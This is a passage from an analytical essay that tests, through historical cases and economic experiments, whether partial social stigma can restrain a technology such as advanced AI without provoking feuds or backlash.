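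Human cloning comes closest of these cases to the standard Zoltu set with incest. Almost everyone condemns it, and most people lose nothing by obeying the norm. But people can still discuss it openly, and philosophers have defended it in print for decades without becoming outcasts.

Heritable gene editing is a harder test because some people badly want it. Doctors can already edit the cells of a patient with an inherited disease, but the patient may still pass the mutation on. Editing an embryo would change the DNA of the resulting child and that child's descendants. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done this to twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

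He was punished after the births. He had worked largely in secret, and several scientists in the United States had known of his intentions and not reported them. The norm did not prevent the first breach, although it may have discouraged others. A Russian biologist who announced similar plans in 2019 has not reported a pregnancy.

Safety is the main rival explanation. If people obeyed the norm against gene-edited babies mainly because the tools were dangerous, better tools should weaken it. Hunt (2026) explains in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that the original CRISPR tool cuts both strands of the DNA, which in embryos can cause large unintended changes or even the loss of a chromosome. A newer method, base editing, changes a single letter at a time. Two studies in 2026 used it to edit human embryos much more precisely, and one biologist who had considered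 embryo editing a "non-starter" six years earlier told Hunt that it might now become possible as a treatment.

There are signs that this is happening. In June 2025 about 100 people met in Berkeley, California, to discuss the future of human reproduction, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. One aim was to introduce investors to companies, and some attendees hoped to make children smarter as well as healthier. They met at a base of the rationalist community, whose members are known for worrying about AI, so people who fear one technology may be relaxed about another. Reporters identified three startups interested in embryo editing that year. One, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics.

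Origin extracts stem cells from donated embryos and tests which editing tools might correct inherited defects. The work is at a very early stage, and American law forbids using edited embryos to create babies, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Congress imposes the ban through the Food and Drug Administration's budget, by barring the agency from considering applications for such trials. Tie asked NPR to keep the laboratory's address secret for security reasons. But her company has staff, equipment and embryos, and she is arguing for its work in the national press, so the law may now be a greater obstacle to her than stigma.

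### Nuclear power

In February 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station near Wyhl, in south-western Germany, and the utility never built it. Other German plants went ahead despite large demonstrations, and by the late 1990s reactors supplied about 30 percent of the country's electricity. Opponents made more progress through elections. The Green Party, which had grown partly out of the protests, entered the federal government in 1998, and in 2002 parliament passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. It shut eight of the 17 reactors and set a deadline for the rest. The last three closed on April 15, 2023.

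For most of those 48 years, a large part of German society supported nuclear power. The norm against it became nearly universal among politicians only after Fukushima, when parliament approved the new phase-out by 513 votes to 79. By 2023 public opinion had turned again, and a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 percent of Germans thought it wrong to close the last reactors. The reactors closed anyway because the law was still in force and their owners had spent years preparing to shut them. A norm that has become law can therefore stop a technology even after most people no longer hold it.

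Austria banned nuclear power even though nearly half the voters in a referendum supported opening a plant. The plant, at Zwentendorf, was already built when 50.5 percent voted against it in November 1978. It never opened, and parliament banned nuclear power the next month.

Neither country stopped nuclear power beyond its borders. France had large protests too, yet it built more than 50 reactors, which came to supply about 70 percent of its electricity. World nuclear generation reached a record in 2024, when China was building more reactors than any other country. Stopping nuclear power in Germany does most of what is needed to keep German towns free of reactor accidents. A national ban would do much less to protect people from a technology that could harm them just as much wherever it was built.

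In the United States, cost is a stronger alternative to stigma as an explanation for why reactor building declined. American utilities cancelled almost every reactor they ordered after 1973. The cancellations began well before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected and interest rates were rising. But opposition can also raise costs. If a utility spends $5 billion on a plant in equal yearly amounts and pays 10 percent interest, a plant that takes five years to build has cost about $6.1 billion by the time it opens. If lawsuits and design changes stretch construction to ten years, the cost rises to about $8 billion, even if the utility buys no extra concrete or labour. Critics can therefore make a plant uneconomic without persuading anyone that it is wrong, although many delays had nothing to do with protest.

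The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island shows that a local refusal could be enough to stop a plant. After Three Mile Island, federal rules required an evacuation plan for the area around each plant. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that it could not safely evacuate Long Island and refused to help plan for it. The utility spent about $6 billion on Shoreham, then agreed in 1989 to abandon it, and the plant never sold power commercially. Shoreham depended on the county's cooperation in the same way that Pornhub depended on the card networks.

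Massachusetts also tried to block Seabrook, a nuclear plant just over the border in New Hampshire where police had arrested more than 1,400 protesters in 1977, by refusing to help plan for an evacuation. Federal regulators changed their rules so that the utility could submit its own evacuation plan, and one of Seabrook's two planned reactors opened in 1990. Opponents can block a technology by withholding their cooperation only as long as no one more powerful can remove the need for it.

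Reactors remain expensive even where opposition is weak. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and the project cost around $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. This suggests that American utilities would have built fewer reactors than they once planned even without protests. The stigma has also faded as demand for electricity has grown. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner plans to restart, and in 2025 Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law.

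### Genetically modified crops

Opponents of GM crops in Europe relied heavily on shops. In 1996, two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled, cheaper than ordinary purée and popular at first. By 1999, after much bad publicity, both had stopped selling it, and the large British chains were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products. A few companies sold most of the country's groceries. Each could switch ingredients at little expense, but risked losing customers to a rival if it became known for selling "Frankenstein food".

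Governments followed, and the European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 several member states announced they would block approvals until there were stricter rules. Farmers elsewhere, mainly in the United States, Argentina and Canada, kept planting GM crops, and the area planted worldwide roughly doubled, from about 40 million hectares in 1999 to 81 million in 2004. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the European moratorium had caused undue delay, but European approvals for planting have remained rare. In recent years farmers in Europe have grown only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

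Europe nevertheless continued to buy GM crops. Its farmers import large quantities of GM soybeans for animal feed, and EU rules require a label on GM food but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed. Shoppers can avoid labelled GM food, but few ask what the animals were fed. The norm moved planting to other continents but left much of the trade intact.

Disapproval of genetically modified (GM) crops had more effect on wheat, which people eat directly. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a herbicide-resistant wheat it had developed for North America. Many American and Canadian farmers had opposed it, partly because they feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would reject their harvests. Neither government had banned the wheat, and most of these farmers had no moral objection to GM crops, but the importers' disapproval was enough to make planting it a commercial risk. Farmers were also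 planting less of the type of wheat Monsanto had modified, which gave the company another reason to hesitate. In 2020 Argentina became the first country to approve a GM wheat for planting, but it still waited for Brazil, its main customer, to agree to imports.

Stigma was only one cause of Europe's rejection of GM crops. In March 1996 the British government admitted that eating infected beef was the likely cause of a fatal brain disease, after years of assuring people that beef was safe. GM soybeans arrived from America later that year, when trust in food regulators was very low. The early crops also helped farmers control weeds and insects but offered shoppers almost nothing, so shoppers could easily refuse them. A product with obvious benefits for its users would have been harder to stigmatise. In December 2025 negotiators for the EU's member states and the European Parliament agreed to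 exempt many gene-edited plants from most GM crop rules.

### Landmines

Anti-personnel landmines keep killing farmers and children long after a war ends. A campaign against them led to the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans its members from using, making, storing or selling them. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not. The treaty has no court of its own and sets no fines. Its members report on their stockpiles, and campaigners publicise violations.

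The norm against anti-personnel mines had substantial effects even though the largest armies rejected it. Members of the treaty banning the mines destroyed more than 55 million from their stockpiles, the legal export trade almost disappeared, and most of the countries that had once made mines stopped. Even the United States, which never signed, used hardly any after the Gulf War of 1991 and went decades without making new ones. Some of this restraint was easy, because mines also endanger the army that lays them, and rich countries had other weapons and did not expect an invasion. But mines still had some military use, since the American military pushed hard to keep the right to use them in Korea.

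Restraint weakened when some members of the Mine Ban Treaty began to see antipersonnel mines as necessary for their survival. Russia has used these mines on a huge scale since invading Ukraine in 2022. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. A country at war cannot complete its withdrawal, so Ukraine declared in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations instead. The United States had already agreed in November 2024 to supply Ukraine with mines.

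All five countries that left the treaty share a border with Russia. Norway does too, but its government stayed in, so the stigma still had some influence on a country in a similar position. The stigma had held for a quarter of a century in states that gave up little by obeying it, but it failed in several of them within four years of the invasion. A stigma on AI might be similarly fragile if governments came to believe that AI was about to give a hostile country a decisive military advantage.

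### Behaviour genetics and research on intelligence

Miller's own example of effective stigma was left-wing hostility to research on intelligence and to behaviour genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences in behaviour. The number of papers published in behaviour genetics is a rough test of whether stigma restrained the field. *Publication Trends Over 55 Years of Behavioral Genetic Research* (Ayorech, Selzam and colleagues, 2016) found about 47,000 papers from 1960 to 2014 in a large psychology database, although a spot check suggested that a quarter of these did not belong in the count. The field grew slowly in the 1960s and 1970s. From 1995 its output almost doubled every five years, and almost 20,000 papers appeared between 2010 and 2014.

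Miller also said that hostility had kept the work out of leading journals. The share of the field's papers published in its own journal, *Behavior Genetics*, fell from 12 percent in the 1970s and 1980s to 1 percent in 2010–2014, as the work spread through psychology and psychiatry and into economics and political science. If other journals had shut the field out, its papers should have been concentrated in *Behavior Genetics*. The count does not show how many papers the most prestigious journals rejected.

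These figures show that the field kept growing, but its growth may still have slowed, since nobody knows how fast it would have grown with less opposition. The figures also combine subjects that attract very different amounts of hostility. More than a third of the papers are about animals, and few people object to research on fruit flies. Research on intelligence could have stagnated while the rest of the field grew.

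The geneticist Robert Plomin, who helped count the papers, writes in *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* (2023) that twin and adoption studies of intelligence began well in the 1920s, but the rise of Nazi eugenics "squelched" them. In 1963 *Science* published a review of 52 studies which suggested that genes substantially influence IQ, but the review received only 22 citations in five years. A 1969 article by Arthur Jensen, which touched on ethnic differences, received 900 in the same length of time and made the subject notorious. Critics attacked researchers' motives as well as their methods. Plomin writes that genetic research nevertheless grew exponentially in the 1970s. He helped lead that growth, so he may be inclined to remember it as a triumph, but his account doesn't fit the idea that open hostility held the field back.

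Technology also helps explain why this research started slowly and later boomed. Until the 2000s, researchers had no cheap way to read hundreds of thousands of points in a person's DNA. Once they had one, they carried out very large studies, even on the sensitive subject of schooling. *Mapping Research on Genetics and Educational Outcomes*, a 2026 review of 387 publications, found minimal output before the 2000s and rapid growth afterwards. *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (Okbay, Wu and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from three million people. Researchers could hardly have assembled a sample of that size if their field had been under a strong and widely shared stigma.

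### What researchers avoid

Stigma can still affect which questions researchers ask and what they say in public. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, including Miller, surveyed 470 professors in late 2021 about ten controversial conclusions, such as the claim that evolution explains some psychological differences between men and women. The professors rated their reluctance to share their beliefs about each conclusion at work on a scale from 0 to 100, and the averages ranged from 26 to 50. Those who thought a conclusion was true were usually more reluctant to speak, so a listener at a conference would get a distorted idea of what psychologists believe. Tenured professors, who are very hard to fire, censored themselves as much as untenured ones.

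The professors were much more afraid of punishment than they were willing to inflict it.

| Punishment | Average fear of it, for sharing one's own beliefs | Average support for it, against a scholar with a taboo conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks or shaming on social media | 64 | 11 |
| Ostracism | 55 | 15 |
| Insulting labels | 53 | 10 |
| Dismissal | 18 | 6 |

The two columns are not exactly comparable, because the support questions concerned genetic or evolutionary explanations of race and sex differences, while many professors held milder beliefs. The pattern looks like pluralistic ignorance, but the fear may be reasonable if a small group is ready to act. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, a review that Clark led, cites surveys in which between 9 and 25 percent of academics supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who reported controversial findings. If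 each of 30 colleagues independently has a 9 percent chance of supporting such a campaign, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one will, so a tolerant majority does little to reassure someone who fears a single loud accuser. However, only about a tenth of the professors whom Clark and colleagues invited took part, and those with strong feelings about censorship may have been more likely to answer.

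Researchers who are reluctant to speak may still continue their research. *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) came closer to measuring changes in the research itself. In 2003 Republican members of Congress attacked several grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, as a waste of money. Most of the grants were for studies of sexual behaviour. An amendment to cancel five of them failed by two votes, and a congressional employee then sent the NIH a much longer list that a conservative Christian group had compiled. The NIH reviewed the studies, defended them all and withdrew no money, so the researchers suffered publicity and worry but no formal punishment.

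Two or three years later, Kempner surveyed 82 of the 162 scientists involved. Half had removed words such as "gay" or "sex workers" from later applications, often without changing the study. Another 7 percent had reframed their research to make it less sensitive, and 17 percent had dropped a study or decided not to renew one. Four people had changed jobs because of the controversy, and one of them left academic research. But about a tenth had felt proud to be on the list, and some said the attack had made them more determined to finish.

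This partial stigma was enforced very mildly, but it still led about one in four of these scientists to change or abandon a study. That is hard to reconcile with the profit claim's assumption that mild disapproval does almost nothing, although scientists who need public grants are easier to frighten than companies with paying customers. The effect on the whole field was probably smaller, because the survey covered only people whose work had been a target. Other scientists may also have taken up the topics they dropped, and 74 of the 82 had already applied to the NIH again.

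Restricting access to data can hold back research more than the risk to a scientist's reputation does, and it apparently lets a few officials obstruct work that many scientists would allow. The NIH controls a database that combines the genomes of several million people with details of their health, education and income. In City Journal's *Don't Even Go There*, the geneticist James Lee complains that the agency refused him and his colleagues some of this data, or withdrew it later, because it considered genetic research on intelligence and education "stigmatizing". He says that none of the studies concerned race or sex differences. His account is one-sided, but *How (not) to approach controversial genetics research* mentions another researcher, Stuart Ritchie, who reported a similar refusal.

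The same controls failed to stop people willing to hide their purpose. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* (McIntire, 2026) describes how a fringe group obtained NIH data through Bryan Pesta, a professor at Cleveland State University. Emails from a later lawsuit show that a member of the group advised him to ask for data on sex differences as "a sneaky way" to study race and intelligence. Pesta denies misleading the agency. The group then produced at least 16 papers claiming biological differences in intelligence between races. Mainstream geneticists reject the papers as biased and unscientific. The NIH suspended Pesta's access in 2021 and the university fired him in 2022, but his former collaborators have continued to use the results.

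One case doesn't show that stigma usually leaves a field to people who don't mind deception, though Zoltu feared a similar outcome for AI. The NIH has approved more than 92,000 requests for data since 2007, and McIntire found records of at least 63 cases of improper release, unapproved use or poor security, though the agency may have missed others. The group's members might also have published the same claims if respectable scientists had faced no restrictions, but they would have had more competition.

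Miller's claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. Hostility has made some researchers quieter, changed what others study and made useful data inaccessible, but behaviour genetics still grew rapidly once better tools were available.

### Technologies that left few traces

These examples are all famous, which makes them a poor sample. A technology becomes a well-known case of restraint because people fought over it and something changed. Suppose stigma restrains 10 technologies out of 100. If historians write about nine of those 10, but only 18 of the 90 that stigma failed to restrain, then stigma will have worked in a third of the recorded cases but only a tenth of all cases.

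People can also overlook restraint. If an engineer drops an idea because colleagues find it repugnant, there may be no product, protest or law for a historian to find. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, argues that people underestimate restraint for this reason, because they remember dangerous weapons that exist more easily than those nobody built, which end up in footnotes. Maas points out that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. He also mentions radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up, and a design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

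Few of these decisions can be confidently attributed to stigma. Governments also abandoned technologies because of high costs, duplication or bureaucratic infighting. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation. He finds genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". He lists about 160 candidates and says many still need much more investigation.

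A better study would select technologies when they first became controversial, before anyone knew how they would turn out, and follow all of them. Until someone does this, nobody can say how often a partial norm restrains a technology. The claim that a norm must be universal to restrain a technology is easier to judge, because a few clear exceptions refute it. Austria kept a finished nuclear power station closed after 50.5 percent of voters rejected it, and Germany shut its last reactors against the wishes of most Germans. A norm that is far from universal can therefore stop a technology within one country if its supporters can write it into law, although none of these contested norms stopped a technology everywhere.

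## When does a contested norm cause conflict?

Whether a punishment settles a dispute or starts one can depend on whether the person punished accepts the rule. A fisherman who takes more than his village allows may pay his neighbours' fine without complaint if he agrees with the limit and knows he broke it. But if he never accepted the limit and thinks it favours families with bigger boats, he may see the fine as theft and take revenge. Economists call this counter-punishment, and a chain of it a feud. People are in normative conflict when they hold different rules about what one ought to do. In these terms, Zoltu's conflict claim predicts that normative conflict over a technology will lead to feuds instead of restraint.

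### Feuds in the laboratory

Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) studied this in *Normative conflict and feuds* with a public-goods game, in which each player divides some money between a private account and a group account. Money in the group account grows and benefits every member, but a player gets back less than a dollar from each dollar they contribute, so a selfish player contributes nothing and benefits from what others give. Players who resent this can reduce one another's earnings, and anyone they punish can strike back. In some groups, all members gained equally from the group account, while in others some gained more, so players could honestly disagree about how much each person should give.

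*Covenants before the swords* (Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair, 2020) used a similar game, whose payoffs illustrate the disagreement. Each of four players has 20 tokens. Every token put in the group account pays 0.6 tokens to each of two high-return players and 0.3 to each of two low-return players, or 1.8 in total. The high-return players earned their position by doing better at a word-coding task.

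| What the players contribute | Each high-return player earns | Each low-return player earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| High-return players 20, low-return players 5 | 30 | 30 | 120 |
| High-return players 20, low-return players 10 | 36 | 28 | 128 |
| Everyone 20 | 48 | 24 | 144 |

The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but the high-return players then earn twice as much as the others. If the low-return players give only 5 tokens each, all four earn the same. A low-return player who gives 5 can sincerely believe this is a fair share, while a high-return player sees 15 tokens held back and punishes them for it.

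In the 2012 experiment, punishment was about three times as likely to start a feud in the unequal groups as in the equal ones. Players contributed at similar levels in both, but feuding in the unequal groups destroyed as much money as the extra cooperation had produced. Punishment therefore restrained selfishness and caused conflict at the same time. Campaigners against a technology might accept such a loss, since they don't measure success by everyone's total income, but people outside the dispute would have less reason to accept it.

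People also retaliate against punishment when they have no obvious disagreement about fairness. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, found that players avenged about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperative players became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than when nobody could punish.

Retaliation can keep reducing the gains from punishment even after many rounds. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested this with 120 students, who played 30 rounds in groups of four with equal returns for everyone. Players gave about 5 of their 20 tokens when nobody could punish, and between 12 and 14 when they could, whether or not victims could retaliate. But their earnings differed. In the last 15 rounds, players earned 22.7 tokens a round without punishment, 27.7 with punishment but no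 retaliation, and 24.3 with both. The difference between 24.3 and 22.7 was not statistically significant, though with only ten groups in each condition, the study could have missed a modest gain.

Retaliation also depends on who does the punishing. In *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis (2023) compared punishment by the victim of an offence with identical punishment by an unaffected outsider. People were 66 percent more likely to retaliate against the victim, which would mean, for example, retaliating about 50 times in 100 instead of 30. Survey respondents were also more inclined to suspect a victim of ulterior motives. Miller expected lawyers, accountants and programmers who had lost their jobs to start the backlash against AI, and developers could easily dismiss them as having a grudge.

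Many people avoid the risk of retaliation by withholding help instead of confronting an offender. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, staged acts of littering in public. Bystanders confronted about 20 percent of litterers who needed no help, but only 9 percent of those who did. They helped just 12 or 13 percent of litterers, compared with 43 percent of people who hadn't littered. Worse littering made people angrier and more worried about retaliation, but no more likely to punish it. The suppliers and investors in Miller's essay would also punish developers by withholding help, as would an engineer who never applies for a job, which leaves the company with nobody to retaliate against.

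### When two rules leave no room for a deal

Most normative conflicts don't become feuds, and one reason is that people rarely insist on everything they think they deserve. Winter, Rauhut and Helbing (2012), in *How Norms Can Generate Conflict*, express this in a short model. Two people must divide a pot of money, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Let N be the share that a person believes to be fair, and let k be how strongly that person cares about fairness. A share x that falls short of N is worth x − k(N − x) to them, so they will refuse anything below

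kN/(1 + k).

Two people can reach a deal only if their minimum shares add up to no more than the whole pot. If they believe in the same rule, their fair shares add up to exactly the whole pot, so their minimums never total more than that.

Suppose one person earned 90 percent of the pot and thinks shares should follow effort, while their partner thinks each should get half. If k is 2 for both, they will accept no less than 60 and 33 percent respectively, which leaves about 7 percent of the pot to spare. If k is 4, their minimums rise to 72 and 40 percent, and no division satisfies both. Their opinions about fairness are the same in both cases, but they would sacrifice more to uphold them when k is 4.

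To test the model, Winter and colleagues sent 92 students in Leipzig a text about the Palace of Westminster and quizzed them on it five days later. Students earned a euro for each correct answer. A computer paired them and pooled their earnings, and one student in each pair proposed how to divide the total. The students had to state in advance what they would offer and accept for every amount a partner might have earned, which showed what rule each used to divide the money. As proposers, 54 percent favoured equal shares and 39 percent favoured shares in proportion to effort.

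Winter and colleagues then worked out what would happen in every possible pairing of students. Students with different rules failed to agree 39 percent of the time, but students with the same rule also failed 32 percent of the time, because they differed over how much self-interest the rule allowed. Among students who proposed shares in proportion to effort, it made almost no difference whether the partner held the same rule. Unequal effort mattered more, with the chance of failure rising from 25 percent when two students had earned similar amounts to 55 percent when one had earned nearly everything.

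These results weaken Zoltu's contrast between a shared norm that restrains and a partial one that divides, because sharing a norm prevented only some of the disputes. In the model, the aim of a stigma also seems to affect how much conflict it causes. A critic who wants AI to advance more slowly and a developer who wants to keep working could both accept some loss of speed, but no such compromise exists between a critic who wants the work to end and a developer who regards it as a duty.

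Some conflict may be unavoidable whenever a norm changes. *Research Group "Mechanisms of Normative Change"*, a description by the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods of a research programme Winter led, treats normative conflict as the most basic mechanism behind new norms. A new norm starts with a few people, who will clash with followers of the old one even if everyone means to behave well.

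### Talking before punishing

Koch and colleagues tested whether conversation could prevent feuds. They put 204 students into groups of four to play the unequal game described above for 20 rounds. Some groups could chat online and punish throughout. Others could punish throughout but could chat only from the eleventh round. A third set could chat throughout but never punish.

| First ten rounds | Average contribution, out of 20 | Average earnings per round |
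|---|---|---|
| Talk and punishment | 15.2 | 31.5 |
| Punishment only | 11.9 | 24.3 |
| Talk only | 11.3 | 29.0 |

Where players could both talk and punish, 87 percent of their conversations produced an agreement, and they kept 81 percent of the agreements. Without the threat of punishment, they agreed nearly as often but kept only 56 percent of their agreements. Groups that could punish rarely did so if they had agreed. Their members took an average of 0.2 tokens a round from one another, compared with 4.1 in groups that had failed to agree. The difference was already large in the first three rounds, before anyone had a history of punishment to resent, though peaceable people may simply find it easier to agree.

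Talking helped much less after a feud. Half of the groups that began without chat had at least one feud in the first ten rounds. When the feuding groups could talk, 44 percent reached explicit agreements that lasted for the rest of the game, compared with 88 percent of the groups that had not feuded. The feuding groups also continued to punish about 20 times as heavily as the others.

Koch and colleagues distinguish between not knowing what others think is fair and knowing that they disagree. Most of the feuds seem to have come from not knowing, since conversation prevented so many of them. The players did disagree, but once they learned each other's views they usually compromised, often with the low-return players giving more than 5 tokens but fewer than 20. A dispute over a technology may be harder to settle, because it involves far more than four people and they don't all have to keep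 dealing with one another. The critics and developers of AI have also been explaining their views for years, so ignorance of each other's views probably explains little of their remaining disagreement.

### Condemnation that runs ahead of opinion

A harsher penalty can weaken a norm if the people who must impose it think it excessive. The legal scholar Dan Kahan called this the problem of "sticky norms" in *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (2000). Legislators may pass a severe law against conduct that many people still regard as normal, such as drink-driving a few decades ago. Police then hesitate to arrest, prosecutors to charge and jurors to convict. People who see this reluctance conclude that the conduct is not so bad, which strengthens the attitude that the law was meant to change. In eighteenth-century England, where theft of goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty,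 juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings to avoid imposing it.

Officials may differ in the longest prison sentence they will tolerate for an offence. If their limits are spread evenly from zero to ten years, 80 percent of them will enforce a two-year sentence, and an offender who comes before them can expect 1.6 years on average. Half will enforce a five-year sentence, which raises the average to 2.5 years. Only a tenth will enforce a nine-year sentence, so the average falls to 0.9 years. The nine-year sentence is then the weakest deterrent of the three, and officials let off nine offenders in ten.

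Kahan's remedy is to start with a penalty mild enough for most officials to impose. As they enforce it, the public gets used to thinking of the conduct as wrong, and legislators can then raise the penalty without losing the officials' support. He thought smoking had followed this course. Minnesota required no-smoking areas in many public places in 1975, and bans covering whole workplaces and bars became common only decades later. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to under 12 percent in 2022. Taxes and medical evidence contributed a great deal to the fall, so we can't tell from it how much the gradual approach achieved. The approach also took decades, and Zoltu doubted that AI's critics have that long.

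A strict law can sometimes reduce a behavior even when much of the country rejects the norm behind it, but it can also cause violence. National Prohibition, which outlawed the sale of alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, met widespread defiance, and many juries refused to convict. Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that drinking nevertheless fell at first to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then recovered to 60 or 70 percent within several years. Gangs fought over the illegal trade, and voters eventually repealed the ban.

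A mild penalty also needs some support from opinion. *Deviant or Wrong?* reports an experiment where people could repay or exploit a partner's trust. Neither a weak punishment alone nor information alone about what others did or approved of made people more trustworthy. A weak punishment did help when people also learned that most others thought it right to repay trust, but only if repaying it required fairly little sacrifice. Developers of advanced AI would give up a great deal by stopping, so mild disapproval may do little more than prepare the way for stronger pressure.

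Kahan wrote about law, but friends and employers who are expected to shun someone face a similar choice. The stigma Miller imagines would require parents to disown their children and landlords to turn tenants away. A mother who thinks her son's job at an AI company is a mistake may be willing to tell him so, but if the only approved response is to cut him off, she will probably defend him instead.

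### The moral duel

Knight Lee, a commenter who shares Miller's fear of AI, made a related objection in a 2025 exchange with him, arguing that a movement can call its opponents evil only after most people agree with it. In parts of India where most people are vegetarian, disapproval does seem to deter meat-eating. Where few people see anything wrong with meat, an activist who calls meat-eaters evil makes onlookers decide whether the meat-eater is wicked or the activist is wicked or foolish. Lee called this a "moral duel" and thought it lowers the standing of both sides. A movement with 90 percent support can withstand the loss because its opponents will run out of goodwill first, but one with 1 percent support needs all the credibility it has, particularly if its warnings sound like science fiction.

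Miller accepted that a tiny minority could harm itself in this way, but he denied that critics of AI are one. He said that, according to polls, most people already had serious concerns about AI but did not know they were in the majority, a case of pluralistic ignorance. Lee then recalled a survey in which 55 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 12 percent disagreed. Lee admitted being confused that the movement could look like both a majority and a tiny minority.

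The two descriptions are compatible, because someone can want governments to take a risk seriously without thinking the people creating it are evil. Suppose half of that 55 percent believe AI developers are reckless enough to deserve shunning, and the other half think they are well-meaning people in a dangerous race. An activist who calls the developers evil then starts with the support of about 28 percent, and may lose some of the other half. A poll on whether people would refuse to befriend, hire or rent to an AI researcher would be much better evidence for Miller's case than one about extinction.

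Lee also favoured caution because many of the recognised experts on AI work in the field, and some run the companies. People relied on doctors to learn that cigarettes were harmful, and on climate scientists to learn about global warming. If activists treat AI experts as villains, fewer of them may be willing to confirm publicly that the danger is real. Lee suggested that anyone set on condemning people should at least condemn chief executives, who have less moral standing than ordinary researchers. Lee's example was the suffragette Constance Lytton, who blamed political leaders but wrote kindly of the policemen and prison guards who carried out their orders. This advice would reduce conflict with the researchers Miller most wants to resign, but researchers who feel no blame also have less reason to do so.

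### Violence against abortion clinics

Players in laboratory experiments can lose only a little money, so evidence about the kind of conflict that worried Zoltu has to come from campaigns in which some activists turned to crime.

Americans have disagreed about abortion for half a century. Most opponents protest peacefully, but Mireille Jacobson and Heather Royer, in *Aftershocks* (2011), counted more than 300 acts of extreme violence against abortion providers between 1973 and 2003. Using these records and data on providers, abortions and births, they found that abortion services declined where attacks took place. But many women travelled elsewhere, so the overall effect was much smaller.

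Researchers can easily mistake displaced services for lost ones. If attacks in a hypothetical county cut the number of abortions there by 100, but 80 of the women go to the next county instead, the real reduction is 20. Someone who studies only the first county will overstate it fivefold. Researchers who measured the effect of stigma on AI at a single company would make the same mistake if its staff moved to a competitor.

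The effect can be greater when very few people provide a service. In 2009 a gunman murdered George Tiller, one of a handful of American doctors who performed abortions late in pregnancy. His clinic in Wichita, Kansas, closed, and the city had no abortion clinic until 2013, when one opened in the same building.

The violence also led the government to protect the clinics. In 1994, a year after the murder of another doctor, Congress made it a federal crime to obstruct, threaten or injure people who provide or seek abortions. Opponents achieved far more through the courts. In 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and more than a dozen states soon banned nearly all abortions. But travel and pills sent by post offset much of the bans' effect. The Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, estimates that the number of abortions nationwide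 rose from about 930,000 in 2020 to more than a million in 2023.

### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Huntingdon Life Sciences was a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other firms. In 1997 a television documentary showed its staff hitting dogs, and in 1999 a small group of activists began a campaign to close it. Some campaigners used threats and intimidation, and in 2001 attackers beat the managing director outside his home.

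The campaign frightened off many of the businesses that Huntingdon needed. The Royal Bank of Scotland stopped lending to the company in 2001, and its insurance broker and auditor left over the next two years. In 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed the listing of Huntingdon's parent company on the morning it was due. A few people had made it dangerous to deal with Huntingdon, and each supplier could avoid the danger by giving up one customer. Most of the British public accepted animal experiments for serious medical research, so these businesses were not following a general norm.

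Huntingdon survived because the government intervened. The Bank of England gave it an account, and the government arranged insurance that private firms would no longer provide. In 2005 Parliament created new offences to protect the suppliers of animal research. An American jury convicted six activists in 2006, and in 2009 a British judge sentenced seven more to between four and 11 years in prison for conspiracy to blackmail. The campaign ended in 2014. Huntingdon merged with another company the following year and continued under a new name.

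Animal research in Great Britain kept growing overall, from about 2.7 million procedures in 2000 to 3.7 million in 2010, largely because scientists were breeding more genetically modified mice. Activists had more success against individual buildings. Cambridge University abandoned a planned primate laboratory in 2004, partly because of security costs. In the same year a contractor withdrew from a new animal laboratory at Oxford. Work there stopped for about 16 months, but the university opened the building in 2008. Hundreds of students and scientists marched in support of the Oxford laboratory in 2006, after years when few researchers had dared to defend animal experiments in public.

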